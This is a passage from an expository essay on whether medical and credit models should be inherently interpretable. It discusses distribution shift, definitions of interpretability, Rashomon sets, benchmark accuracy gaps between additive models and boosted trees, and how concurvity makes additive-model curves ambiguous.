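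The arguments of London, Krishnan and McCoy and colleagues apply to every kind of model. London's point about lost accuracy doesn't apply to Rudin's equal-performance rule, but it does count against Varshney and Alemzadeh, who would accept some loss. London's warning about mistaking associations for causes is more serious for interpretable models than for opaque ones. Few people would look at a million network weights and conclude that asthma protects against pneumonia, but a table with a line for asthma makes that conclusion easy to draw.

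### How far models resemble drugs

Grote argues that claims about a model's performance transfer to new settings less well than claims from a drug trial. A trial specifies who receives the drug and at what dose, and the tablets contain the same compound in every hospital, whereas a model's inputs depend on what each hospital records. A hospital may label its data differently, treat a different population or use another make of camera. Such a difference between the cases a model learned from and those it is used on is called distribution shift. Changes in practice also cause it, as when a better treatment changes the link between a patient's symptoms and the chance of dying.

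Developers usually test a model on patients whom they set aside from the same dataset. Such a test estimates

$$R_P(f)=E_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ a patient's data, $y$ the true outcome, $\ell$ the cost of an error and $P$ the source of the data. The hospital needs to know $R_Q(f)$, the same average over the patients it will actually treat, whose data come from a different source $Q$. Suppose the model is wrong for 5% of 10,000 test patients. The 95% confidence interval runs only from about 4.6% to 5.4%, but it applies to $P$. A larger test set from the same hospital would narrow the interval without saying anything more about $Q$.

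Grote describes a study of deep learning models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The models had high accuracy, but many relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. A test set from the same source contains the same clues, so using them raises a model's score.

Rare disasters are difficult to rule out with any test, including a drug trial. If a model causes none in 10,000 cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the 95% upper limit), or about 300 disasters per million patients.

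Cinà and colleagues also call the drug analogy misguided because medicine already demands different levels of understanding for different tools. Hospitals, for example, let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines, because the machines can fail in ways the operator has to control. Cinà and colleagues add that trials are slow and expensive, often enroll unrepresentative patients and can soon be out of date.

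A hospital that uses an opaque model on the strength of an internal test is not following London's advice, and many models have not passed the kind of test London has in mind. *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis*, a systematic review, found that several studies with good accuracy had used only internal data or a single organization's records, and that few had used data from many institutions. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* reports that external validation, meaning tests on data from outside the developers' own sources, was also uncommon in dental imaging. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* adds that accurate prediction and benefit to patients are separate properties that each need their own evidence.

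Supporters of testing can reply that external validation and monitoring deal with these problems directly. Suppose a second hospital records missing blood pressure readings as zero. The model's error rate there will probably reveal the problem, whereas its blood pressure curve looks the same in both hospitals. Grote, who prefers interpretable designs, accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in new settings. London (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, traces many difficulties to the way medical practice and health systems shape the data and the places where hospitals use the models, and reading a model does not change those conditions.

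Grote doubts that better data will be enough, because privacy rules keep medical datasets small and those datasets contain too many misleading clues to remove. Grote prefers a neural network with interpretable components, since very simple models may not be feasible for tasks such as reading mammograms.

External validation would miss the asthma fault, just as ordinary testing would, if every hospital treats pneumonia patients with asthma aggressively. Monitoring would reveal the fault only after hospitals had begun sending these patients home. A randomized trial of the admission decision would also reveal it, but some patients might die as a result. Reading the model's asthma term revealed the fault without putting any patients at risk.

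Cinà and colleagues therefore suggest using explanations to discard clinically implausible models before a trial begins. London's examples show that this is risky, because doctors would have approved a term wrongly implying that beta-carotene prevents lung cancer. They might also reject a surprising term that is true. Such screening is worthwhile only if experts judge terms correctly often enough, which trials with planted errors could measure.

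## The case that readability is necessary but not sufficient

The third position combines parts of the other two. Its supporters argue that people should be able to read any model that guides high-stakes decisions, but that readability alone does not justify using it. They build on Lipton, who argued in 2016 that "interpretability" names several different properties, and that researchers were calling models interpretable without saying which property they meant or giving any evidence that the model had it.

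Besides simulatability and decomposability, Lipton describes a third property, algorithmic transparency, which concerns how the model learns. Training a linear model provably leads to a single solution, whatever the data, but no such proof exists for deep neural networks. That guarantee matters to a hospital that retrains its model automatically every month, but it doesn't help a patient who wants to check a score.

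The properties can also conflict. A linear model often matches a neural network only after experts have heavily reworked its inputs, and those inputs may then mean nothing to a doctor. The network is harder to analyze mathematically, but it uses raw measurements that the doctor recognizes. Lipton therefore rejects the general claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, and asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to say which definition they mean. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares the performance of many such models, still describes the concept as ill-defined.

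The philosopher Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, accepts that there are several kinds of interpretability but denies that the concept is ill-defined. Someone who knows how a linear model responds to a change in one place knows how it responds everywhere. Knowing how a decision tree treats one group of cases doesn't reveal how it treats the others, so the reader has to see how the tree divides up all the cases. Räz compares this to mathematics, where different theorems need different methods of proof but mathematicians can still tell whether a particular proof works. On this view, a claim that a particular kind of model is interpretable can be precise even without a general definition of interpretability.

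### What the reader has to bring

Sokol and Vogt shift attention from the model to its reader. They call a model transparent if its workings are open to view, and argue that transparency is a prerequisite for understanding but does not guarantee it. They use a formula from earlier work by Sokol and Flach:

$$\text{Explainability} = \text{Reasoning}(\text{Transparency} \mid \text{Context})$$

Transparency provides material to reason about, such as the curves of an additive model. A person or an algorithm then has to reason correctly about that material in context, which includes what the model is for and what the reader already knows.

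Understanding can fail at each step. A linear model with only a few terms is normally easy to read, but its inputs may be embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent a text or an image. The reader can then see every weight, yet "input 212 has a weight of 0.7" means nothing to anyone, and Sokol and Vogt say that no form of reasoning will help much. The people who misread the drawing of a decision tree had all the information they needed but reasoned about it incorrectly.

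Some reasoning only requires following the steps shown, but explaining the asthma term in the pneumonia model required outside knowledge, which the doctors had.

Developers can adapt a post-hoc explanation to its audience, for instance by giving a doctor a chart and a patient a sentence. An inherently interpretable model has a fixed form, which is harder to adapt. Sokol and Vogt warn that such a model may therefore be clear to its engineers but not to other people it affects. They argue mainly from examples and report no experiments of their own, so they show that a transparent model can be unclear to people it affects but not how often this happens.

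### Why neither property guarantees the other

An invented example shows that a model can be readable without being correct, and vice versa. Suppose a hospital estimates each patient's risk of falling during a stay. The rule starts at 2%, adds 6 percentage points if the patient takes sedatives, and adds 4 points if the patient has fallen before. Suppose the records of many thousands of patients confirm all four risks the rule can produce. Someone then copies the rule into a new system and swaps the 6 and the 4 by mistake.

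| Patient | Observed risk | Original rule | Swapped rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Earlier fall only | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| Sedatives only | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Both factors | 12% | 12% | 12% |

The swapped rule is as short as the original, and a nurse can apply it just as quickly, but it is wrong for two of the four groups. Reading it will not reveal the mistake, because both versions sound sensible. If those two groups are the same size, the average predicted risk will still be right, so a test that checks only the average would also miss the mistake.

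Suppose a programmer builds a neural network with a thousand weights that gives the same four answers as the original rule. The network is as correct as the rule, since every patient gets the same number from both, but nobody could work out the rule by looking at the weights.

How a model is written down affects its readability but not its correctness. Räz similarly distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand the world.

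Real data can produce the same problem without a copying mistake. In Lipton's example of a linear model that relates flu to vaccination, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. This is probably because vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated, so vaccination serves as a sign of vulnerability in a model that lacks those inputs. Both versions are easy to read, but a reader who saw only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Zhang and colleagues raise the related problem of nonidentifiability in additive models.

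### How the position answers the other two

Most advocates of interpretable models would accept all of this. Rudin and colleagues write that such models do not necessarily create trust and may create distrust, since they only let users decide whether to trust them. The disagreement is about what else to require. Rudin's proposed duty compares an interpretable model with an opaque one but sets no standard that either must meet before a hospital uses it. A nurse who reads the swapped rule would probably decide to trust it. The third position also requires the hospital to check all four groups against its records, however clear the rule is.

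The problem with relying on testing is that tests are better at showing that a model fails than at showing why. Suppose a second hospital adopts the invented network, which predicts that 5% of its patients will fall, and 7% do. The hospital may use stronger sedatives, have slippery floors, or rarely record earlier falls. With the written rule, staff could see that it uses only two facts, check how they record each one, and change a number if necessary. With only the network, they would have to experiment on it or retrain it, and they might not know what the retraining changed.

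Testing can still give some idea of what a model relies on. Grote describes a neural network that predicts acute kidney injury. Its developers set the weights of individual inputs to zero to see how its predictions changed. Grote considers this a useful check, but thinks the network has too many inputs for the check to guarantee stable performance.

Reading a model will not explain every failure either. Grote also describes a network for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, that had outperformed specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor. Someone had to look at the clinic to find that cause, because inspecting the network could not have revealed it.

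### When a model is too large to read

An additive model with 300 inputs has the same form as one with five, so the form alone does not show whether anyone can read it. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, calls additive models highly interpretable only if they are simple enough, which usually means a small number of smooth curves. Even a fairly simple model becomes hard to interpret when it chooses among several diagnoses instead of giving a yes-or-no answer, partly because each input may then need a separate curve for every diagnosis.

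A model's size matters less if people don't have to take it all in at once. Sokol and Vogt accept, with some caveats, that an additive model can remain interpretable at any size because people can study its terms one at a time. They cite the finding that people can hold only about seven items in working memory, but add that with repeated exposure people learn to store new information as familiar units.

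Reading one term at a time is enough to answer some questions, such as whether the model treats asthma as protective. It does not work when many small terms act together. Suppose each of 300 inputs adds 0.01 to a patient's log-odds. Together they add 3.0, which raises the predicted risk from 5% to about 51%. A doctor could check all 300 terms, find nothing to object to, and still be unable to say why the predicted risk is so high.

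Decision trees have a similar problem. Lipton points out that the size of a tree can grow much faster than the number of steps in one prediction. For example, a balanced tree that sorts patients into 1,024 groups contains 1,023 questions, but each patient answers only ten of them. An auditor looking for bad rules therefore has over a thousand questions to check, even though a patient can easily follow a single prediction.

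Researchers sometimes limit a model's size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, for example, restricts the depth of its standard decision trees so that a person can work through them. Räz doubts that a general limit is possible, because readability depends on the number of inputs, the size of the model, how irregular its curves are, and how its inputs interact. Designers often have to trade these off. A small tree may contain complicated interactions and still be easy to follow, while an additive model without interactions may have curves that nobody can summarize. Räz therefore treats interpretability as a matter of degree.

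Size may also affect how easily a computer can explain a model. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) studies how much computation it takes to explain an additive model's output. It treats inputs with a few fixed values, other discrete inputs, and continuous inputs separately, without assuming that the additive form makes every case easy.

It therefore makes little sense to call a 300-input model readable without saying who will read it and what they need to find out. If the claim specifies both, a hospital could test it by asking those readers to find that information using the model.

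### Whether readability is really necessary

Critics mainly object to the word "necessary". In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) collects statements that interpretability is necessary or crucial for trusting AI, including ones from Google and from NIST, the US standards agency. Shen points out that few researchers have studied how interpretability and trust are related. People trust many systems they cannot read. Aircraft collision-avoidance systems work without human intervention, and doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first, then gradually trust the device.

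Shen also gives a general argument. Trusting a model means expecting it to fulfill a "contract", which specifies the tasks, the data the model will meet and the standard of success. The model's trustworthiness is then

$$P(S = 1 \mid B)$$

where $S = 1$ means that the model fulfills the contract and $B$ is all the available evidence about its behavior. Anyone who can run the model at will on any data can measure how well it fulfills the contract. Looking inside may provide further evidence, but it is not required. Shen adds that for complex systems it is not enough either, since software engineers who can read every line of a complicated program still run it before they trust it.

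Taken literally, the third position is also stricter than Rudin's equal-performance rule. A hospital that treated readability as necessary would have to reject an opaque model even if trials showed it saved more lives.

Supporters can reply that running a model is often not enough to test it. A tester also needs to know what counts as a failure and the true outcomes for the relevant cases. The invented falls network has two yes-or-no inputs, so anyone can try it on all four kinds of patient. A network with 40 such inputs would have about a trillion possible combinations, and the hospital would have no patients to compare with most of them. Sometimes, as with pneumonia patients who have asthma, no hospital could ethically collect the outcomes that matter.

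Shen accepts that reading a model takes less data than testing it, and sometimes none. Reading a model can also help when nobody has defined the contract precisely, since a person may see that a model is unfair before working out which definition of fairness it violates. It is especially good at exposing faults. If people see that an image classifier recognizes chocolate sauce by the spoon that usually appears with it, they can predict that it will do badly on pictures without spoons. Shen thinks such insights are much weaker evidence that a model will work well than that it will fail.

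This supports a narrower claim than advocates of interpretable models usually make. Lipton observes that people ask for interpretability when test scores fail to capture what they care about. If testers can define success and collect the relevant outcomes, a model does not need to be readable to be safe. If they cannot, as in the pneumonia case, people need some way to examine how the model works before it harms anyone.

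Räz also argues that people cannot challenge a decision about them unless they know, to some extent, what the model does. This could justify requiring readable models in courts and welfare offices even where readability does not make decisions safer.

Even the narrower claim does not show that the model must be inherently interpretable. The spoon example concerns an image classifier, and Rudin accepts that a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the X-ray network's reliance on the word "portable". To show that a hospital needs an inherently interpretable model, supporters would also have to show that people reading such a model catch dangerous faults that people using post-hoc explanations miss.

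## Do interpretable models predict less accurately?

Rudin's proposed duty is easy to defend if interpretable models are as accurate as the alternatives. If they are less accurate, the extra errors harm the people the model is used on, such as patients whose illness is missed or borrowers who are wrongly denied loans. These people rarely have a say in which model the hospital or bank picks.

### Why a good simple model may exist

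Rudin's optimism rests on the many models that fit most data about equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after a 1950 Kurosawa film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as

$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F},\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ \hat{L}(f)\le\hat{L}(\hat{f})+\theta\}$$

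Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models considered, $\hat{L}$ is the average error on the training data, $\hat{f}$ is the model with the lowest such error, and $\theta$ is how much more error than $\hat{f}$ a model in the set may have. A person has to choose $\theta$. If the error is the share of wrong predictions and $\theta$ is 0.01, a model that makes 1,000 more mistakes per 100,000 people than $\hat{f}$ still belongs to the set.

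The argument is that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. Semenova and colleagues first prove this for an artificial case. Suppose a complex class contains 100,000 models, a fraction $r$ of them are near-best, and someone picks $k$ of the 100,000 at random and calls those the simple ones. The chance that at least one simple model is near-best is at least

$$1-(1-r)^k$$

If 1% of the models are near-best, a random sample of 526 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one, but the chance is only about 0.5% if one model in 100,000 is near-best.

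Semenova and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't assume random choice, since scoring systems aren't chosen at random in practice. It requires that a small change in a model's predictions change its error only slightly, that the Rashomon set be large, and that every near-best complex model have a simple model close to it. The result follows mostly from the third condition, because a simple model that predicts almost the same as a near-best one must be nearly as accurate. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check on real data.

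In these proofs, a "simple" model is one from a smaller or less flexible class, which does not guarantee that anyone in a hospital could follow it. One of the approximation results they list concerns models that output only $N$ different values. Such a model can match any function with values between 0 and 1 to within $1/(2N)$, so it needs 50 values to get within one percentage point. But each value can apply to a region of any shape, however hard to describe.

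The evidence for "probably" is therefore largely empirical. Semenova and colleagues fitted decision trees of increasing depth, or polynomials of increasing degree, to 52 public datasets. In all 52, training error fell at first and then leveled off as the models grew more complex. They also found that different algorithms tend to score alike when the Rashomon set is large. From this, Rudin and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that if algorithms such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression score about the same on a dataset, it is worth searching for a simple model. The pneumonia data fit this pattern, since the five models Caruana and colleagues compared all had AUCs of about 0.84 to 0.86. When the scores differ widely, the rule gives no reason to expect an accurate simple model. Having many good models also has a drawback, since they may give conflicting accounts of the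 same data.

### Comparisons on tables

Most of the evidence concerns tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a named fact about it. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early comparison by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs. They found "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data.

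A larger comparison is less favorable. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 datasets by hand, kept the 51 that represented realistic prediction tasks, and ran 16 kinds of model on them. They rank the models with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten comparisons out of eleven. They also report how much lower the best model's error is than each model's own, averaged over the datasets. These are results at launch, after tuning and after combining several tuned versions of each model:

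| Model | Type | Elo | Average gap to the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1446 | 9.1% |
| EBM | Additive model | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | Many combined trees | 1201 | 14.9% |
| Linear or logistic regression | Linear model | 919 | 30.6% |

By these ratings, LightGBM would beat the EBM in about 80% of comparisons, but the loss per task is usually modest. For yes-or-no outcomes, Erickson and colleagues measure error as 1 minus the AUC. If the best model had an AUC of 0.900, the EBM's 14.4% gap would mean an AUC of about 0.883, and LightGBM's 8.3% gap would mean about 0.891.

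The two studies are compatible. An EBM had the lowest error on two of the 51 datasets and did slightly better than random forests on average, so opaque models are not always more accurate, but good boosted trees usually are. Both teams had a stake in the results, because one of Kruschel's co-authors developed one of the additive models their study compared, and several of TabArena's authors developed models that it ranks.

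Opaque models have improved quickly since then. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on many tables, so they can predict from a new table with little or no further fitting. In May 2026 *TabPFN-3* (2026) reported that its model ranked first on TabArena. By September, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), every method in the top ten was either a foundation model or a highly optimized system that combines many models automatically. In November *TabAbax* (2026) listed 99 methods, with Kumo-Tabular first at an Elo rating of 1957, TabPFN-3.5 at 1859 and TabPFN-3 down to 1626. Elo ratings depend on which methods take part, so these numbers are not comparable with the 2025 ones. But a method's gap to the best model grows if the best model improves and the method doesn't, so the EBM's 14.4% is probably too low by now.

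The choice among interpretable models matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 of them on 216 datasets. For predicting a number, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were clearly ahead, and linear models came last. For choosing between two classes, most methods' scores overlapped, and the EBM had only a slight lead. The study includes no opaque models, so it cannot measure the accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable one. Its results do suggest that estimates of that loss based on a linear model will often be too high.

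### When inputs interact

*Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey, says that complex models tend to be more accurate when the true relation is complex, the data cover each input's range well, and there are enough data. A dataset of 17,379 bicycle rental records meets these conditions. Rentals peak during the morning and evening commutes on working days but have one broad peak around midday on days off. An additive model with a single curve for the hour has to average the two patterns.

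Koike (2026), in *BAM*, shows how much this costs. BAM is a new additive model whose every term is one smooth hill or valley over two inputs. Koike designed it because the curves and heat maps of an EBM can be too jagged for anyone to check against what they know. These are the typical errors on the bicycle data, in rentals:

| Model | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 141.9 |
| EBM with one curve per input | 99.8 |
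| BAM with 15 terms | 66.0 |
| EBM with pair terms | 49.4 |
| XGBoost | 40.6 |

Without pair terms, the EBM's error is about two and a half times XGBoost's. Adding pair terms closes most of the gap, but the default setting allows five pairs per input. With 13 inputs, that is up to 65 heat maps, and few people would study all of them. On four of Koike's other five datasets, the EBM with pair terms matched or beat both XGBoost and a neural network. Koike did not tune the competing models, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

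*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes another design, called a CALM, in which each curve still covers a single input but an input can have several curves for different conditions. For the bicycle data, a CALM draws one curve for the hour on working days and another for days off. Across 24 datasets, CALMs never did worse than a plain additive model, and they matched or beat an EBM with pair terms on more than half, while adding about eight curves on average. To decide where to split the curves, the algorithm first trains an opaque model and uses it to find inputs whose effect varies from case to case.

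### A falls model and a credit model

Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) also used an opaque model to improve a readable one. Their data were health records from Scotland for 220,341 people aged 50 or over, 3.85% of whom had a fall or related injury within a year. The readable model was a Cox regression, the standard method for predicting how soon an event will happen, in which each input multiplies the risk by some factor. They trained a forest of decision trees on the same data and used a post-hoc method to see which inputs the forest relied on and how. Based on the results, they dropped 15 of the 59 inputs, replaced straight lines with curves for age, frailty, body mass index and neighborhood deprivation, and let the effect of age vary with four other inputs.

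The models were judged by the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of people in which the model gives the higher risk to the one who falls sooner. The redesign raised it from 0.715 to 0.719 (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.001 to 0.007), or about four more correct pairs in every thousand. Both versions are readable, so the result measures the benefit of the redesign, not whether readability reduces accuracy. Starting from all 409 available inputs raised the C-index only to 0.722, which suggests that Cox models had little more to gain from these records.

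*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) found a much larger gap using 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, 15.2% of which ended in default within a year. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network 0.792. By Rudin and colleagues' rule of thumb, a difference this large is a reason to doubt that a simple model of equal accuracy exists. However, logistic regression is one of the weaker interpretable models, and an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which the study did not include, might have closed part of the gap.

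Alcarva also compared how the models treated a marginalized ethnic and socioeconomic group by dividing the group's approval rate by that of other applicants, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. Logistic regression scored 0.67, although it did not use group membership as an input, and the more accurate neural network scored 0.58. Alcarva then trained a model with a penalty for outputs that reveal an applicant's group. This raised the ratio to 0.84 and kept the AUC at 0.765, better than the plain logistic regression on both measures. A lender that chose the logistic regression for its readability would have made less accurate and less equal decisions than it needed to. Reading the coefficients would not have revealed the 0.67, because that ratio also depends on who applies.

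### Images, text and signals

None of these comparisons applies to images, text or recordings. Erickson and colleagues left out datasets that others had made by converting such material into tables, because they could not tell whether table methods still made sense for those tasks. At least 16 of the datasets they rejected were pictures of handwritten digits or letters.

In a table, a column such as blood pressure means the same thing in every row, so a model can learn a curve relating it to the outcome. What a pixel shows changes from image to image. If a tumor appears an inch further left in the next scan, different pixels show it, and an additive model with one curve per pixel can't use what it learned from the first scan to detect it. A word's meaning similarly depends on the words around it. A neural network can learn patterns of neighboring pixels or words and recognize them wherever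 they occur, but people usually have no names for these patterns.

People can sometimes extract a model's inputs from the raw data themselves. The 2HELPS2B score uses only six yes-or-no facts, but a trained reader must first find five of them in an EEG recording. A concept bottleneck model automates that step with a neural network that predicts named concepts, such as the patterns in a recording. The model then bases its output on those concepts. This last step can be as readable as a scoring system, but the network that detects the concepts remains opaque.

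### Small average gaps and rare cases

All the scores above are averages, and the Rashomon set admits models by their average error, so a negligible gap can consist of very large errors for a few people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital has records of 100,000 patients. Of these, 10,000 take only drug A, 10,000 take only drug B, 200 take both and the rest take neither. One patient in a hundred dies, except among those on both drugs, of whom 30% die. An additive model with one term for each drug cannot represent a danger that comes only from the combination. Here it is next to a model that can:

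| | One term per drug | Combination included |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk for patients on both drugs | 2.6% | 30% |
| AUC | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Average squared error | 0.0105 | 0.0103 |

The AUC is the same because both models rank the patients on both drugs highest. It is low because the models use no other information about the patients. The squared error differs by about 1.5%. But if doctors review everyone whose predicted risk is above 5%, the additive model will flag none of the 200 patients, about 60 of whom will die.

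Adding a pair term for the two drugs would fix this. But algorithms often choose the pairs that most reduce the average error, and 200 patients in 100,000 have little effect on it. If the danger required three drugs together, pair terms could not represent it. An opaque model could represent either case, but it also learns by reducing the average error, so it might ignore the 200 patients. A pharmacist who reads the additive model could at least see that it has no term for the combination.

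Standard benchmarks would not show which model is safer for such patients. TabArena uses only datasets for which a random split into training and test cases is appropriate, so the test cases resemble the training cases. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested its models on outcomes from a range missing from the training data, but it included no opaque models, so it cannot show whether interpretable ones do better there, as Varshney and Alemzadeh expect. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with a simple model and measuring the gain from each increase in complexity. For a safety-critical use, that measurement has to include separate error rates for the groups in which a mistake would be most dangerous, even if collecting enough cases takes years.

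## Do the parts of a readable model mean what they seem to?

Anyone can see which terms a generalized additive model (GAM) contains, and *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) calls the plotted curves "an exact description of how GAMs compute a prediction". But a doctor will usually read an age curve as the effect of age, and the same patient records can support very different age curves.

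### Curves that trade places

Zhang and colleagues review how this happens. In the simplest case, a constant $\Delta$ moves from one curve to another:

$$f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)=\big(f_1(x_1)+\Delta\big)+\big(f_2(x_2)-\Delta\big)$$

Centering the curves, as EBMs do, rules this out. Pair terms create a similar problem, because a heat map for age and blood pressure can absorb part of the effect of age alone. Designers prevent that with an orthogonality constraint. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) uses both remedies:

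$$\int s_i(x_i)\,dF_i=0,\qquad \iint s_i(x_i)\,h_{ij}(x_i,x_j)\,dF_{ij}=0$$

Here $s_i$ is the curve for one input, $h_{ij}$ is a pair term and $F$ is the distribution of the inputs. The first condition centers the curve. The second requires the curve and the pair term to be uncorrelated, but training only penalizes violations, so small correlations remain.

Neither condition stops two curves from trading with each other when their inputs are related. This is the problem of concurvity, in which some function of one input is nearly equal to a sum of functions of the others, $h_i(x_i)\approx\sum_{j\neq i}h_j(x_j)$. One can then add any multiple of $h_i$ to one curve and subtract the matching amounts from the rest:

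$$\sum_d f_d(x_d)\approx\big[f_i(x_i)+\Delta h_i(x_i)\big]+\sum_{j\neq i}\big[f_j(x_j)-\Delta h_j(x_j)\big]$$

This changes the shape of the curves as well as their height.

The extreme case is a duplicated input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital takes each patient's temperature with two thermometers that always agree, and that a model uses both readings. The average reading is 37°C, and each degree above it really adds 0.3 to the log-odds of dying. All three of these models fit the records equally well:

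| Model | Thermometer 1, per degree | Thermometer 2, per degree | Both read 39°C | Thermometer 2 sticks at 37°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| B | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| C | +0.9 | −0.6 | +0.6 | +1.8 |

Model A turns into model C when $\Delta=0.6$ and each $h$ is the number of degrees above 37. Every curve in the table averages zero, so centering does not rule any of them out. Testing the models on the hospital's records would not distinguish them either, because the thermometers always agree there. Someone reading model C would conclude that a high reading on the second thermometer protects patients. The choice of model also matters for safety. As the last column shows, when the second thermometer fails, model B gives a feverish patient half the correct contribution and model C gives three times as much.

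Inputs are rarely exact duplicates but often near-duplicates. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) describes housing data in which average rooms and average bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8. The sum of the two inputs' curves is well determined for houses like those in the data, but the individual curves are not. According to *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a shortage of data has the same effect. A linear model with more inputs than cases always has redundant inputs, and very flexible curves can become redundant by fitting a small sample too closely.

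Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the problem with synthetic data, where they know the right answer. The outcome is $2X_1^2+X_5^3+2\sin(X_6)$ plus random noise, so it depends directly on inputs 1, 5 and 6. Input 5 is the square of input 3 plus a little noise, so $X_3^6$ is a good stand-in for $X_5^3$. Neural additive models, whose curves are small neural networks, had a test error of 0.528 when fitted to inputs 1, 5 and 6, and 0.539 when fitted to inputs 1, 3 and 6. The difference is about as large as the variation between training runs (roughly 0.01), and the noise alone accounts for an error of about 0.5.

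A hospital could reasonably choose either model, and its doctors would then conclude that input 3 matters or that input 5 does, depending on the model. Both conclusions are partly true, because input 3 does affect the outcome, but only through other inputs. A doctor who wanted to change the outcome by changing input 3 would need to know this, and the curves do not show it.

### A penalty for redundant curves

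One remedy is to discourage redundant curves during training. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, add a penalty equal to the average correlation, ignoring sign, between the outputs of each pair of curves:

$$R_\perp=\frac{2}{p(p-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\mathrm{Corr}\big(f_i(X_i),f_j(X_j)\big)\big|$$

where $p$ is the number of inputs. They prove that exact concurvity is impossible if all these correlations are zero. In one test, the second input was the absolute value of the first, and the outcome equaled the second. Without the penalty, the two curves' outputs had a correlation of 0.92. With it, the correlation fell to −0.03 and the model stayed about as accurate.

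When Siems and colleagues gave the model two identical inputs, the penalty pushed it to use only one of them. Which one it used varied with the random starting point, because both fit the data equally well. In the thermometer example, the penalty would rule out models B and C, leaving either model A or its mirror image, which relies entirely on the thermometer that later sticks. The resulting model is easier to read, but a reader may wrongly infer that the unused input is irrelevant.

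Zhang and colleagues tried the penalty on a harder case, with two inputs that had a correlation of 0.9 and the outcome

$$\min(x_1,x_2)-0.1x_1-0.1x_2$$

Each input's own effect slopes gently downward, while the interaction between the inputs slopes upward. Strengthening the penalty made the curves less correlated, but they still depended on each other nonlinearly, so a reader could not tell what each input contributed. The paper suggests a penalty that also detects nonlinear dependence. That might separate the curves, but it could not distinguish between two identical inputs either.

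### Accurate models that disagree

The fitting method can matter as much as the data. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared nine ways of fitting additive models on ten datasets. The four best methods had average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

Three methods for predicting reoffending, fitted to records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, had AUCs of 0.742 to 0.745 but differed on the effect of race. Two showed a clear effect, while the third, a variant of the EBM, showed almost none. At each step, this variant improves the curve of whichever input helps most, so it can pick up the information in race through stronger inputs that correlate with it. The standard EBM, which updates each input's curve in turn, did show an effect. A judge who saw only the variant might conclude that race plays no part in the score, when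 the method had probably captured the pattern in the curves of other inputs.

Chang and colleagues also looked at intensive care records, where one input measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Staff rarely measure it in healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The EBM's curve drops sharply at exactly 332, so a reader can discover the filled-in values. A smoother method couldn't represent the drop, so it distorted the curve from 300 to 600 and underestimated the risk of patients in that range.

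However, not every jump in an EBM's curve is real. Chang and colleagues replaced the patients' outcomes with artificial ones that followed a smooth blood pressure curve, and the EBM still learned a jump at 225. Overall, they recommend tree-based models such as EBMs, partly because these reveal oddities in the data. Caruana, who helped develop EBMs, is a co-author.

Later work has done more to explain these disagreements than to remove them. Zhang and colleagues argue that neural additive models make concurvity worse because their curves are more flexible. *The Quadrilateral Loss* offers a useful check. If two independent methods disagree about a curve where data are plentiful, at least one has not finished training. The check fails when inputs are strongly related, because both methods may then have found good answers even though their curves differ.

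### Reading log-odds as probabilities

Even a well-determined curve is easy to misread, because most risk models add up log-odds, and the same change in log-odds can mean different changes in risk. The curve in the invented hospital's pneumonia model shows that asthma subtracts 0.4 from any patient's log-odds. That lowers a risk of 50% to 40%, but a risk of 2% only to about 1.3%.

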